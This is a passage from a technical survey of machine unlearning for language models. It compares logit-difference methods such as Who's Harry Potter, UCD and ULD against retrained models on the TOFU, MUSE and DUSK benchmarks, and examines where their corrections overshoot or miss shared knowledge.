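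The second failure occurs on the content that the target has learned best, because more training makes almost no difference there. If the target gives a name a probability of 0.98 and the reinforced model gives it 0.99, the odds have only doubled. Lowering the name's probability to 0.20 would take a strength of about 7.5, which would also multiply every accidental difference between the two models by 7.5.

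They solved this by changing the target's input text. They had GPT-4 pick out about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and propose a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The target's predictions on the translated passages then became the reference. After "Harry Potter studies", the target predicts "magic", but when an unfamiliar name replaces "Harry Potter", it predicts something ordinary. The weights still contain the books, but the translated text has fewer cues that trigger the memorized content, so the target's predictions are closer to those of a clean expert.

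Translation would have taught the model to introduce Harry as Jon in the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'". The researchers therefore left repeated names out of the training loss and lowered the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared in the passage. They subtracted the clipped difference between the reinforced model's logits on the original text and the target's logits on the translated text, then took the highest-scoring token at each position as a label. They fine-tuned the target to predict these labels from the original text. This changes the target's weights, unlike a correction applied during generation. The fine-tuning took about one hour of processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for the original pretraining.

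To measure what remained, Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's answers to 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks declined slightly (HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, went from 0.577 to 0.557). The model still leaked some of the content, listing Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and completing a sentence about an insult for wizards of non-magical parentage with "Mudblood".

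Most of this success came from the translation. When the researchers used the difference alone, the familiarity score "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3", whatever settings they tried, and the method failed completely on prompts as simple as "Harry Potter's best friends are". With translation alone, they could match the low familiarity score, but general abilities declined more.

The study had no retrained model, so it could not show whether the result was close to correct. Lee and colleagues made that comparison on MUSE, using a simplified version of the method that omits the translation and subtracts probabilities instead of logits. On Books, it lowered verbatim memorisation from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3. But the score on questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, compared with 28.9 for the retrained model, so the model could still answer most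 of what it could before. On News, the model scored below the retrained model on the same kind of questions (21.2 against 33.1) and lost about half of its utility. Merchant and Levy later ran the method on TOFU, where its combined score was 0.56, against 0.78 for the retrained model.

### A clean expert from before the news

Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided the problem on MUSE News by building both helpers from Llama-2-7B, which came out before the benchmark's articles were published and so could not have been pretrained on the forget set. They used the helpers to correct a Llama-2-13B target. They call the method UCD, for unlearning via contrastive decoding. The table gives averages over three runs.

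| Model, MUSE News | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| UCD, strength 1 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 9.6 | 43.9 |
| UCD, strength 0.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | −99.9 | 45.7 |
| UCD, strength 0.1 | 53.3 | 44.4 | −100.0 | 43.1 |

At strength 1, three of the four scores are within about 2.5 points of the retrained model's. Privacy leakage is outside MUSE's target range of plus or minus 5 per cent, although it varied by 6.7 points between runs. At strength 0.5, the answers look fairly similar to the retrained model's, yet the privacy test still detects the forget set almost perfectly. A developer who judged the correction only by the model's answers could easily settle on too low a strength. Strength 1 was the highest value the researchers tried, so the best setting may be higher.

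On TOFU, when the target had to forget 5 per cent of the authors, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test could not distinguish UCD from the retrained model. In one example from the 10 per cent test, the researchers asked for the name of an invented author born in Baku, and the target answered "Elvin Mammadov". The retrained model, which had never read about this author, made up the name "Leyla Qasimova", and UCD produced the same name. The other methods invented different names or repeated the word "story" over and over.

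UCD had higher utility on TOFU than the retrained model, and the same was true with a target model of 70 billion weights. The researchers attribute this to contrastive decoding, which tends to improve text in general. This benefits users, but it also means that the correction did more than remove the forget set's contribution, because an exact correction would have matched the retrained model's utility.

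Suriyakumar and colleagues left out MUSE Books because they could not find a clean expert for it. They could not be sure that Llama-2 had not been trained on the Harry Potter books, so they would have had to pretrain a new model from scratch. MUSE uses ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data does not contain the books. Helper models also need to use the same tokenizer as the target, or the method needs a way to translate between tokenizers, so a clean model from another family is not always easy to use.

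### Putting an unlearned model in the expert's place

If no clean expert exists, a developer can use the best available approximation. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this by replacing the expert with a model that had already been through another unlearning method. For each task they chose the strongest method they had tested, which was always a form of negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model. Its loss levels off as that probability falls, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

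On both TOFU tasks the combination came closer to the retrained model in forget quality than the unlearned model did on its own, and utility held up. On MUSE News the result was less favourable:

| Model, MUSE News | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 38.1 | 1.1 | 46.2 |
| NPO with retain-set training, alone | 1.0 | 28.8 | 64.6 | 34.3 |
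| The same model as expert, full formula | 1.4 | 25.5 | 63.9 | 28.1 |
| The same model as expert, one-sided formula | 3.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 | 39.3 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the full formula as an improvement here too, but their results don't support this. Utility fell from 34.3 to 28.1. Knowledge memorisation also fell, which is an improvement only if lower is always better. The unlearned model already scored below the retrained model on this measure, and the correction moved it further below.

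The substitute expert's main problem in this case was that it had forgotten far too much, rather than kept too much. Its verbatim score was 1.0, compared with 21.0 for the retrained model, and it had also lost general knowledge. The full formula adds the expert's preferences to the target's, including those of the expert's preferences that unlearning has damaged.

With the unlearned expert, the one-sided formula, which never raises a token's score, came closer to the retrained model than the full formula did on all four measures. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that comparing the two helpers still gave useful information about the forget set but much weaker information about the retain set. The one-sided formula keeps the penalties, which mostly apply to forget-set tokens, and discards the increases that a damaged expert would produce.

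Suppose on a retained question the target gives the right answer a probability of 0.70, a plausible wrong answer 0.25 and a nonsense token 0.05. The anti-expert gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and the damaged expert gives them 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. The full formula at strength 1 raises the nonsense token to 0.27, because the expert gives it six times the probability that the anti-expert does. The one-sided formula leaves it at about 0.06 and raises the right answer to 0.80.

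With a clean expert, the full formula instead performed better and came close to the retrained model. The one-sided formula removed too little, leaving verbatim memorisation at 27.1 and privacy leakage at −80.4. Increases are part of the correct answer only when the expert is trustworthy, and otherwise they cause damage. A developer therefore has to know how good the expert is before choosing between the two formulas.

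Replacing the expert with a model unlearned through gradient ascent or gradient difference did not help. Both models scored zero for utility on MUSE News, and a model that answers nothing correctly contains almost no information about what the target should output instead. The substitution can improve on an unlearned model only if that model already approximates the retrained model fairly well.

The method in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, called EASE, does without a clean expert in another way. Both of its helpers start from the target itself, so both begin with the forgotten content. Training then pushes the compensation assistant, which takes the expert's role, towards equal probability for every token on forget-set examples:

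$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss on examples to learn} + \lambda \times \text{distance from uniform on examples to exclude}$$

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. The examples to learn are retained ones that resemble the forget set. Once the assistant's predictions on forget-set examples are flat, the correction there depends only on the anti-expert. On MUSE News with a 7-billion-parameter target model, EASE scored 32.3 for knowledge memorisation, compared with 31.7 for the retrained model. It overshot on verbatim memorisation, scoring 13.1 against the retrained model's 20.2, and had a privacy score of 31.1. Flattening covers only prompts similar to those used in training, so a question phrased very differently could still bring out the residual influence.

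### Establishing that an expert is clean

Invented data, such as the fictitious writers in TOFU, gives the strongest assurance that the expert doesn't carry the forgotten content, because a model that hasn't trained on the benchmark can only guess at it. But real removal requests concern real people and texts, so this assurance doesn't extend to them.

For real text, a training cut-off date is the simplest evidence that a model has not seen it. Using the date requires no access to the training data, and it works well for news, since a model cannot have been trained on an article that did not yet exist. An earlier checkpoint of the target, saved before training reached the forget set, can serve the same purpose. This evidence is only as reliable as the developer's disclosure. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues,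 2025) used recent texts in an experiment and could rule out that Gemma-2 had seen them, but could only call it extremely unlikely that Qwen-2.5 had. A cut-off also doesn't show whether a model has learned older facts that a new article repeats, and it doesn't help with a novel that has been in print for decades.

For older material, a developer can filter the forget set out of the pretraining data and train an expert from scratch. This is more realistic for the expert than for the target because the expert can be much smaller. The difficulty is deciding what to filter, as Liu and colleagues showed. They pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of its training documents, and recorded every case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for about 152,000 sequences. They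 deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

When researchers deleted only exact copies of chosen sequences from the training data, the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of those sequences word for word. When they deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the models completed about 1 per cent. The researchers took a random sample of the sequences that the models could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data, which the filter had missed because of small differences. Under the strictest filter, more of the completed sequences were patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

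A filter that removes more duplicates also removes more ordinary text, because five tokens in a row can be a common phrase. The replacement text also needs checking. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 memorised sequences on OLMo-2-1B and included precautions to keep other data added during training from reintroducing the deleted sequences.

Even a strict filter can miss text that someone has disguised. Liu and colleagues took recent passages of about 250 tokens and created up to 2,000 altered copies of each, for instance by replacing every second token with a random one or changing the capitalisation. Each copy looked garbled and shared no long run of tokens with the original. After fine-tuning on the copies with every second token replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce the original passage. Larger models generally succeeded more often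 under the same conditions.

Paraphrases are even harder to filter, since they can express the same content without sharing any distinctive phrase. Xu and colleagues' paraphrased answers on a single topic averaged about 600 characters and varied widely in length and wording, but a program that groups texts by meaning placed them together. For image models, Xu and colleagues propose also removing the retained examples most similar to the target example. A developer could similarly screen an expert's training text by meaning, but would have to choose a similarity cutoff, and removing a document might also remove something the retrained model should know.

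Testing the finished expert doesn't establish whether it was trained on the forget set. An expert that can't recite a passage from the set may still answer questions about it, as the Books results for *Who's Harry Potter?* show. If the expert does recite the passage, it may have learned it from a near-duplicate that nobody asked to remove. The training records are therefore better evidence than the expert's answers, but most published models' records are not public.

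## What the anti-expert learns besides the forget set

The anti-expert learns more than the content of the forget set, so a clean expert is not enough. The anti-expert can also write grammatical sentences, reason to some degree and answer in the format of its training data, and it keeps most of its base model's knowledge. These abilities raise the logits of ordinary words, and this effect cancels out in the correction only if the expert has the same abilities to the same extent.

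Splitting each helper's logits into parts shows what cancels:

$$z_A(v \mid c) = b(v \mid c) + g_A(v \mid c) + f(v \mid c)$$

$$z_E(v \mid c) = b(v \mid c) + g_E(v \mid c)$$

Here b is the logit from the base model that both helpers start from, and f is the change that comes from the forget set's content. The terms g_A and g_E cover everything else that fine-tuning changed in each helper, such as its answer format or its general confidence. The model difference is then

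$$z_A(v \mid c) - z_E(v \mid c) = f(v \mid c) + \big[g_A(v \mid c) - g_E(v \mid c)\big]$$

The base model's knowledge cancels. Adding the parts like this is a simplification, because fine-tuning can also change how a model uses what it already knows. The bracketed term is an error unrelated to the forget set, and it can affect any text the target writes.

### How unequal training gets into the difference

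TOFU's largest task has 400 questions in the forget set and 3,600 in the retain set. Suppose a developer trains the anti-expert on the forget set and the expert on the retain set, each for ten passes in batches of 32 questions. The anti-expert gets 125 updates and the expert gets 1,125, so the expert will probably become more confident than the anti-expert at answering questions in general.

In a hypothetical example, a geography question that neither set covers has three possible answers. The target and the anti-expert both give them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, while the expert, after its longer training, gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At strength 1, the corrected target has the same probabilities as the expert, although the forget set had no effect on this question and the retrained model would have kept the first answer at 0.50. If the anti-expert had trained for longer instead,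 the correction would have made the target less certain.

Giving the expert and anti-expert the same number of updates creates a different mismatch. To get 1,125 updates from 400 questions, the anti-expert has to go through them 90 times, while the expert goes through its own data ten times. The anti-expert will then memorise exact wording that the target model may never have learned as firmly.

Differences in format cause similar errors. In MUSE Books, an anti-expert trained on the novels learns to predict "said" after a line of dialogue, and an expert trained on the fan encyclopaedia doesn't. Subtracting the difference makes "said" less likely in any story the target model writes, even one unrelated to Harry Potter.

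### Training the anti-expert on one set or on both

Merchant and Levy trained the anti-expert on the forget set alone for MUSE News, but on both the forget and retain sets for TOFU, because TOFU's retain set is about nine times larger than its forget set. If the TOFU anti-expert had trained on the forget set alone, fine-tuning would have shifted it and the expert very differently, and the difference between the two models would have reflected the size of the data sets and the course of training. Instead, the anti-expert trained on 4,000 questions and the expert on 3,600, a gap of only 11 per cent.

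The two designs also estimate different quantities. Let F be the effect of training on the forget set and R the effect of training on the retain set, and suppose again that these effects add. The target's logits are then b_T + F + R, where b_T is its own base logits, and the retrained model's logits are b_T + R.

| Anti-expert trains on | Model difference | Corrected target | Corrected target at strength 1 |
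|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets | (b + F + R) − (b + R) = F | b_T + R + (1 − α)F | b_T + R |
| Forget set only | (b + F) − (b + R) = F − R | b_T + (1 + α)R + (1 − α)F | b_T + 2R |

If the anti-expert is trained on both the forget and retain sets, the correction at strength 1 gives the retrained model. If it is trained only on the forget set, the correction removes the forget set equally well but counts the retained material twice. For example, suppose the target gives the right answer to a retained question a probability of 0.70 and a wrong answer 0.30. The expert gives them 0.60 and 0.40, and an anti-expert that has never seen the retain set gives them 0.20 and 0.80. At strength 1, the correction raises the right answer's probability to 0.93. An anti-expert trained on both sets that agreed with the expert would have correctly left it at 0.70.

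Users may welcome the extra confidence, but the retrained model doesn't have it. This confidence may also partly explain why Suriyakumar and colleagues' method, which trains the anti-expert on the forget set alone, had higher utility on TOFU than the retrained model.

Training on both sets also lets the anti-expert answer questions that combine a fact from each. However, it requires more training, because the anti-expert has to train on retain data as well as the forget set. A deployed model's full retain set is nearly all of its training text, so a developer has to use a sample of it.

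An anti-expert trained only on the forget set is easier to justify when the forget and retain sets resemble each other. The articles in MUSE News were split between the two sets at random, so both helpers learn the same journalistic style. Merchant and Levy also chose the learning rate so that the loss roughly halved over ten passes, which ties the amount of training to how much a helper has learned. In an image-generation test, they randomly assigned half of the dog classes in ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, to the forget set and half to the retain set, so both helpers learned to draw dogs in general. A judging model scored whether each generated picture showed the requested dog. At strength 1, the average score for the forgotten classes fell from 97 to 20 per cent, while the score for the retained classes stayed at 96.

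### ULD: an anti-expert without an expert

Ji and colleagues call their single-assistant method ULD, short for Unlearning from Logit Difference. If the assistant's predictions are flat on everything except the forget set, it has no general ability for an expert to cancel, and the correction needs only one helper:

$$z_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) = z_T(v \mid c) - \alpha\, z_A(v \mid c)$$

This is the usual formula with an expert whose logits are the same for every token. The assistant's training loss has two terms:

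$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[-\log p_A(y \mid c)\big]}_{\text{predict the forget set}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \log p_A(v \mid c)\Big]}_{\text{stay flat on the retain set}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, where y is the correct next token. In the second, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This term reaches its minimum of log |V|, about 10.4 for Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, when the assistant gives every token the same probability. The weight λ is 6.5. Both terms have a lower bound, so training can't diverge as it does in gradient ascent.

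The assistant consists of the first 8 of the target's 32 layers, followed by the target's output layer, which turns internal activations into logits. Ji and colleagues freeze these weights and train a LoRA adapter of rank 32. The adapter has fewer than 20 million weights, while the whole assistant has a little over 1 billion. Because the assistant is made from the target's layers, it uses the same tokenizer, and a developer doesn't need to find a smaller model from the same family. Each training pass took less than a third as long as with NPO, the most efficient competing method with comparable forgetting.

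For each forget-set question, GPT-3.5 wrote two paraphrases of the question and answer, which the assistant was trained to memorise along with the originals. GPT-3.5 also wrote two altered answers, each with a wrong fact, and the assistant was trained to keep its output distribution flat on these. The largest TOFU task had 1,200 examples to memorise and another 1,200 for flatness, made up of 800 altered answers and 400 ordinary retained questions.

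The assistant learns grammar along with the forget set, because predicting a sentence means predicting its ordinary words too. Suppose only one word is grammatical at some point in a forgotten sentence, and the target and the assistant both give it a probability of 0.94 and give three other words 0.02 each. An expert that had learned the grammar would also give the word 0.94, so the correction would not change its probability. With no expert and a correction strength of 0.75, the value used on TOFU, the probability of the grammatical word falls to 0.47. Ji and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the strength below 1 and filtering out unlikely tokens.

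### Results on TOFU and Harry Potter

On TOFU, with Llama-2-7B as the target, ULD had the highest forget quality of the methods Ji and colleagues tested, at every forget set size. The table also gives ROUGE scores out of 100, which measure word overlap with the reference answers. The NPO row shows the variant with the best forget quality on the 10 per cent task. That variant adds training on the retain set.

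| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 10% task | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.62 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Retrained, 10% task | 1.0 | 0.62 | 39.8 | 98.2 |
| ULD, 1% task | 0.99 | 0.62 | 40.7 | 98.3 |
| ULD, 5% task | 0.73 | 0.62 | 41.2 | 93.4 |
| ULD, 10% task | 0.52 | 0.62 | 42.6 | 85.9 |
| NPO with retain-set training, 10% task | 0.29 | 0.53 | 25.7 | 41.1 |

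Utility didn't fall on any task, but one of its nine component scores, the word overlap for retained authors, fell from 98.2 to 85.9 on the 10 per cent task. The assistant's predictions had evidently not become flat for some of the retained authors. Ji and colleagues also reported each method's results at the point in training where its forget quality was highest, which a developer without a retrained model couldn't identify.

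Ji and colleagues give two values for ULD's forget quality on the 10 per cent task. The preprint has 0.48 in the main results and 0.52 in a test of the training data. The published version has 0.52 in both places but keeps 0.48 in an appendix. Both values are far above the 0.05 threshold, and the gap between them is no larger than ordinary variation between runs. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* reports an average of 0.55 over three training runs of ULD, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

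For the Harry Potter test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 400 passages from the books, then tried to make the model unlearn those passages. The retain set was 400 paragraphs of general web text. They gave each model the first 200 tokens of a passage and compared the model's continuation with the original, using ROUGE and a similar measure called BLEU, which counts matching short runs of words. They measured general ability by perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on six standard benchmarks.

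| Mistral-7B | BLEU | ROUGE | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the passages | 0.74 | 8.97 | 9.80 | 67.24 |
| Target | 8.02 | 16.98 | 9.81 | 66.93 |
| ULD | 0.67 | 4.58 | 9.95 | 66.85 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.82 | 5.76 | 14.85 | 61.77 |

ULD kept nearly all of the target's general ability. Ji and colleagues also treat its low overlap scores as a success because they are below those of the model before fine-tuning. But that model is the closest available substitute for a retrained model, so a ROUGE score about half as high suggests that ULD removed too much. The penalty on ordinary words in forgotten passages could be the cause. In one example, a character says that Dumbledore was trying to keep something, and the true continuation is "the Elder Wand from me". ULD continued with "Severus safe until such time his powers returned". This copies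 nothing from the true continuation but reads awkwardly, and it still names a character from the books, whom Mistral could have learned about before the fine-tuning.

The paper's Isaac Newton example shows overshooting more clearly. After five passes of training, ULD's answer to a question about Newton's birth was that he "was never born" but was an English mathematician and physicist. After ten passes, it was that he never existed. A model retrained without one document about Newton would give neither answer.

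### What the paraphrases and altered facts contribute

Ji and colleagues repeated the 10 per cent TOFU task without the paraphrases, without the altered facts and without both.

| Assistant's training data | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 10⁻⁷ | 0.53 | 13.7 | 34.1 |
| Altered facts only | 10⁻⁹ | 0.63 | 43.8 | 84.1 |
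| Paraphrases only | 0.51 | 0.55 | 12.7 | 72.3 |
| Both additions | 0.52 | 0.62 | 42.4 | 86.4 |

(A longer table in the appendix has different numbers for the first three rows. They are identical to the results of three versions of another method in the same table, so they are probably a copying error.)

Without paraphrases, forget quality falls to 10⁻⁷ or lower. Forget quality depends on the probability of a reworded correct answer, and an assistant that has memorised only the original wording may not give the reworded answer a high probability. The subtraction then leaves that answer's probability high. With altered facts but no paraphrases, the overlap score for forgotten authors is 43.8, close to the retrained model's 39.8, so unlearning would appear to have worked if only the generated answers were checked.

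Leaving out the altered facts damages general ability. Utility falls to 0.55, and overlap for the forgotten authors drops to 12.7, far below the retrained model's score. Ji and colleagues explain that without these facts, the assistant overfits and favours a memorised answer even when a similar question is about something else.

The altered answers also partly substitute for the missing expert. An altered answer has the same format and subject as the true one and much of the same wording, and differs mainly in the fact. Where the two begin with the same words, one term of the loss pushes the assistant to predict the next word and the other pushes it towards a flat distribution over next words. This weakens the assistant's preference for the shared wording but not for the true fact. An expert trained on similar questions would cancel the shared wording directly.

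The additions don't help every unlearning method. NPO's utility fell from 0.32 to 0.08 when Ji and colleagues gave it the same data. They acknowledge that suitable paraphrases and altered facts can be hard to create for other data sets. An altered fact is much harder to write for a chapter of a novel than for a question with a short answer. In the Harry Potter test, they used only paraphrases.

### Whether flat predictions extend to unseen knowledge

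ULD trains the assistant to produce a flat output distribution on only a few hundred retained examples, but the target's knowledge extends far beyond them. A method that trains the target directly needs examples of everything the target should retain. Ji and colleagues argue that ULD's examples only have to mark where the knowledge to be forgotten ends, because the assistant has "seen none of the retain knowledge" outside the sample.

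They tested this by removing ordinary retained questions from the assistant's training data while keeping the altered facts.

| Share of ordinary retained questions kept | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 0% | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Utility hardly changed even with no retained questions. The Harry Potter test also supports the argument, since accuracy barely fell on six benchmarks that 400 paragraphs of web text can't cover.

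The assistant's eight frozen layers, however, come from the target, which was trained on all of the retained knowledge. Those layers may hold some of that knowledge in a form that the output layer can decode once the adapter has changed them.

Even a slight preference for the right answer in the assistant would matter, because the correction depends on ratios of probabilities. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a flat assistant gives each token a probability of about 0.00003. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.0003 instead, its predictions still look flat, and the flatness term of the loss rises by only about 0.0002 from its minimum of 10.4. But the right answer is now ten times as likely as any alternative, so at strength 0.75 the subtraction divides its odds against each alternative by 10^0.75, or 5.6. If the target gave the right answer a probability of 0.75 and a wrong one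 0.25, the subtraction lowers the right answer to 0.35 and makes the wrong one more likely.

Later tests on newer models found more damage to retained content. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* ran ULD on the 10 per cent TOFU task with four targets. The Llama-2 results for ULD are averages over three runs.

| Target model | Forget quality | Utility, target | Utility, ULD | Retained overlap, target | Retained overlap, ULD |
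|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 79.1 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 92.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 92.7 | 73.0 |

Overlap on retained questions fell by about a seventh on Llama-2 and by at least a fifth on each newer model, while utility fell only on the largest model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, ULD used all 3,600 retained questions, nine times as many as Ji and colleagues used. The drop in overlap suggests that the assistant model's predictions were not close enough to uniform even on its own training examples, so a larger retain sample may not solve the problem.

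Merchant and Levy tested ULD on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and measured a utility of only 0.42, against the target's 1.00. ULD also forgot less than the retrained model (0.40 against 0.53), and its privacy score of 0.39 was almost the same as the target's 0.38. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* used the same model, forget set and type of utility score, but found that ULD kept about 93 per cent of the target's utility. Neither paper explains why scores fall on newer models. Ji and colleagues chose their settings for Llama-2 and Mistral, so poor tuning could account for some of the loss.

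ULD also lost utility on MUSE, where *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* again averaged three runs. Utility fell from 55.5 to 34.4 on News and from 69.1 to 52.1 on Books. On News, verbatim memorisation was 4.0, far below the retrained model's 20.2, but knowledge memorisation was 41.5, well above the retrained model's 31.7. The assistant had therefore suppressed the articles' wording too much and their facts too little.

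The utility questions in MUSE concern retained text that closely resembles the forget set, such as other BBC articles from the same period. The benchmarks in the Harry Potter test had little to do with the novels. The assistant's predictions thus seem to stay flat on distant subjects and become less flat as the text gets closer to the forget set. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* describes the assistant's logits in this situation as the correct forget-set contribution plus spillover from retained content. The second assistant in EASE is meant to cancel this spillover.

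## Knowledge that belongs to both data sets

The same fact can appear in both the forget set and the retain set. For example, a newspaper may ask a developer to remove its article about an earthquake, while an encyclopaedia in the retain set gives the same date and magnitude. The retrained model would still learn both from the encyclopaedia, so unlearning should preserve them. If the expert and the anti-expert have both learned the fact, it cancels in the subtraction and stays in the target model. But developers usually train the expert on only a sample of the retain set, which may not include the fact.

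In the three-token example, the correction at strength 1 lowered the name's probability from 0.70 to 0.127. The same numbers fit two quite different situations:

| Where the name occurs | Target | Anti-expert | Expert | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set only | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Both sets, but not in the expert's sample | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.127 | 0.60 |

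In the second row, the target would have known the name almost as well without the forget set, but the correction removes it anyway. The right strength would be 1 in the first row and about 0.16 in the second. Because the model difference is the same in both rows, the developer can't tell from the three models' predictions which strength to use and has to look at the data, for instance by searching the whole retain set for the name.

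The risk depends on how many retained documents contain the fact. If the expert trains on a random tenth of the retained documents, it has a 59 per cent chance of missing a fact that appears in five of them, but only a 0.5 per cent chance of missing one that appears in fifty. The correction is therefore most likely to damage rare retained facts, and general benchmarks seldom include questions about those.

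A question that needs one fact from each set causes the opposite error. Suppose the forget set gives an author's home town, the retain set gives the river that runs through it, and a user asks which river runs through the author's home town. The target has learned both facts and gives the right river a probability of 0.70. The expert hasn't learned the town, and an anti-expert trained only on the forget set hasn't learned the river, so each gives three possible rivers one third. Because their predictions are the same, the correction leaves the target's probability at 0.70, although the retrained model could do no better than chance. An anti-expert trained on both sets might give the right river 0.80, and the correction would then lower the target's probability to 0.23. This requires the anti-expert to combine the two facts, which a small model may fail to do even when it has learned both.

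### Four kinds of knowledge

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a branch of information theory that divides what two sources reveal into four parts. Each source has some unique information, some information is redundant because both sources contain it, and some is synergistic, meaning that it only emerges from the two together. The paper's two sources are a model before and after unlearning, but the same division works for a forget set and a retain set. Under ideal training, each model would have the following knowledge:

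| Model | Forget set only | Retain set only | Shared | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Retrained | no | yes | yes | no |
| Expert | no | yes | yes | no |
| Anti-expert, trained on the forget set | yes | no | yes | no |
| Anti-expert, trained on both sets | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The forget set contributes the knowledge that the target model has and the retrained model lacks. This includes knowledge found only in the forget set and synergistic knowledge, which requires both sets. An anti-expert trained on both sets differs from the expert in the same two kinds of knowledge. An anti-expert trained only on the forget set lacks the synergistic knowledge, so comparing it with the expert misses that part of the contribution. It also lacks the knowledge found only in the retain set, which adds an unwanted difference from the expert.

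*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) bases an unlearning method on the same idea. It defines the forget set's marginal information by comparing the model's outputs on the retain set with its outputs on the two sets combined. This information is zero when the forget set adds nothing to the retain set, and approaches the forget set's full information as the retain set shrinks to nothing.

Some researchers want unlearning to remove more than this. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works towards "deep unlearning", in which nobody can infer the removed fact from what the model retains. If a forget set names someone's employer and a retained document gives their work email address, a retrained model could infer the employer from the address. This is correct behaviour by the retrained standard but a failure of deep unlearning. A pair of helpers is meant to match the retrained standard, so a developer who wants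 deep unlearning has to add the email address to the forget set.

### DUSK: the same facts in five documents

Neither TOFU nor MUSE separates shared facts from the rest when it scores a model. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to do this. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors, with 20 facts about each, and write them up in five documents, each in a different style: a career timeline, a feature story, an interview, a news report or a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, with one profile in each. The other sixty are divided evenly, twelve per document, and each has five profiles in the same document to keep the amount of training equal.

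The career timelines are the forget set. An ideal method removes their wording and everything about the twelve professors who appear only there, but keeps the facts about the sixty professors who appear in both data sets. Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B. The scores below measure word overlap with the right answers, except in the last column, which gives average accuracy on six general benchmarks. The RMU method pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text in a random direction while holding its activations on retained text in place.

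| Model | Forget-only facts | Shared facts | Retain-only facts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

The retrained model lost almost nothing on shared facts. With every unlearning method, the model lost at least a quarter of its score on those facts and still answered far more of the forget-only questions than the retrained model did. General ability barely changed, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

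The losses on retain-only facts are partly a product of the test, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method at the first epoch in which the retain-only score fell below 70. Comparing the columns is more informative. Relative to the retrained model, scores fell more on shared facts than on retain-only facts under eight of the methods, and by about the same amount under RMU.

Seven of the nine methods also reproduced less of the forget set's wording than the retrained model did. Like ULD on MUSE News, they suppressed the text too much but didn't suppress its unique facts enough.

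Overlap also complicates testing whether a model was trained on the forget set. Even with a retrained model, the career timelines score as more familiar than text about unknown professors, because 60 of the 72 professors in the timelines also appear in the retained documents. A method that made the two kinds of text equally unfamiliar would have removed too much.

None of the nine methods uses a pair of helper models when it generates text. DUSK would be a suitable benchmark for such a pair, but a fairly easy test of the sampling problem, because each shared professor appears in all four retained documents. An expert trained on any one of those documents would still have training data on all sixty professors. A harder version would put each shared fact in only one retained document and leave that document out of the expert's training sample.

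### BLUR: two questions in one prompt

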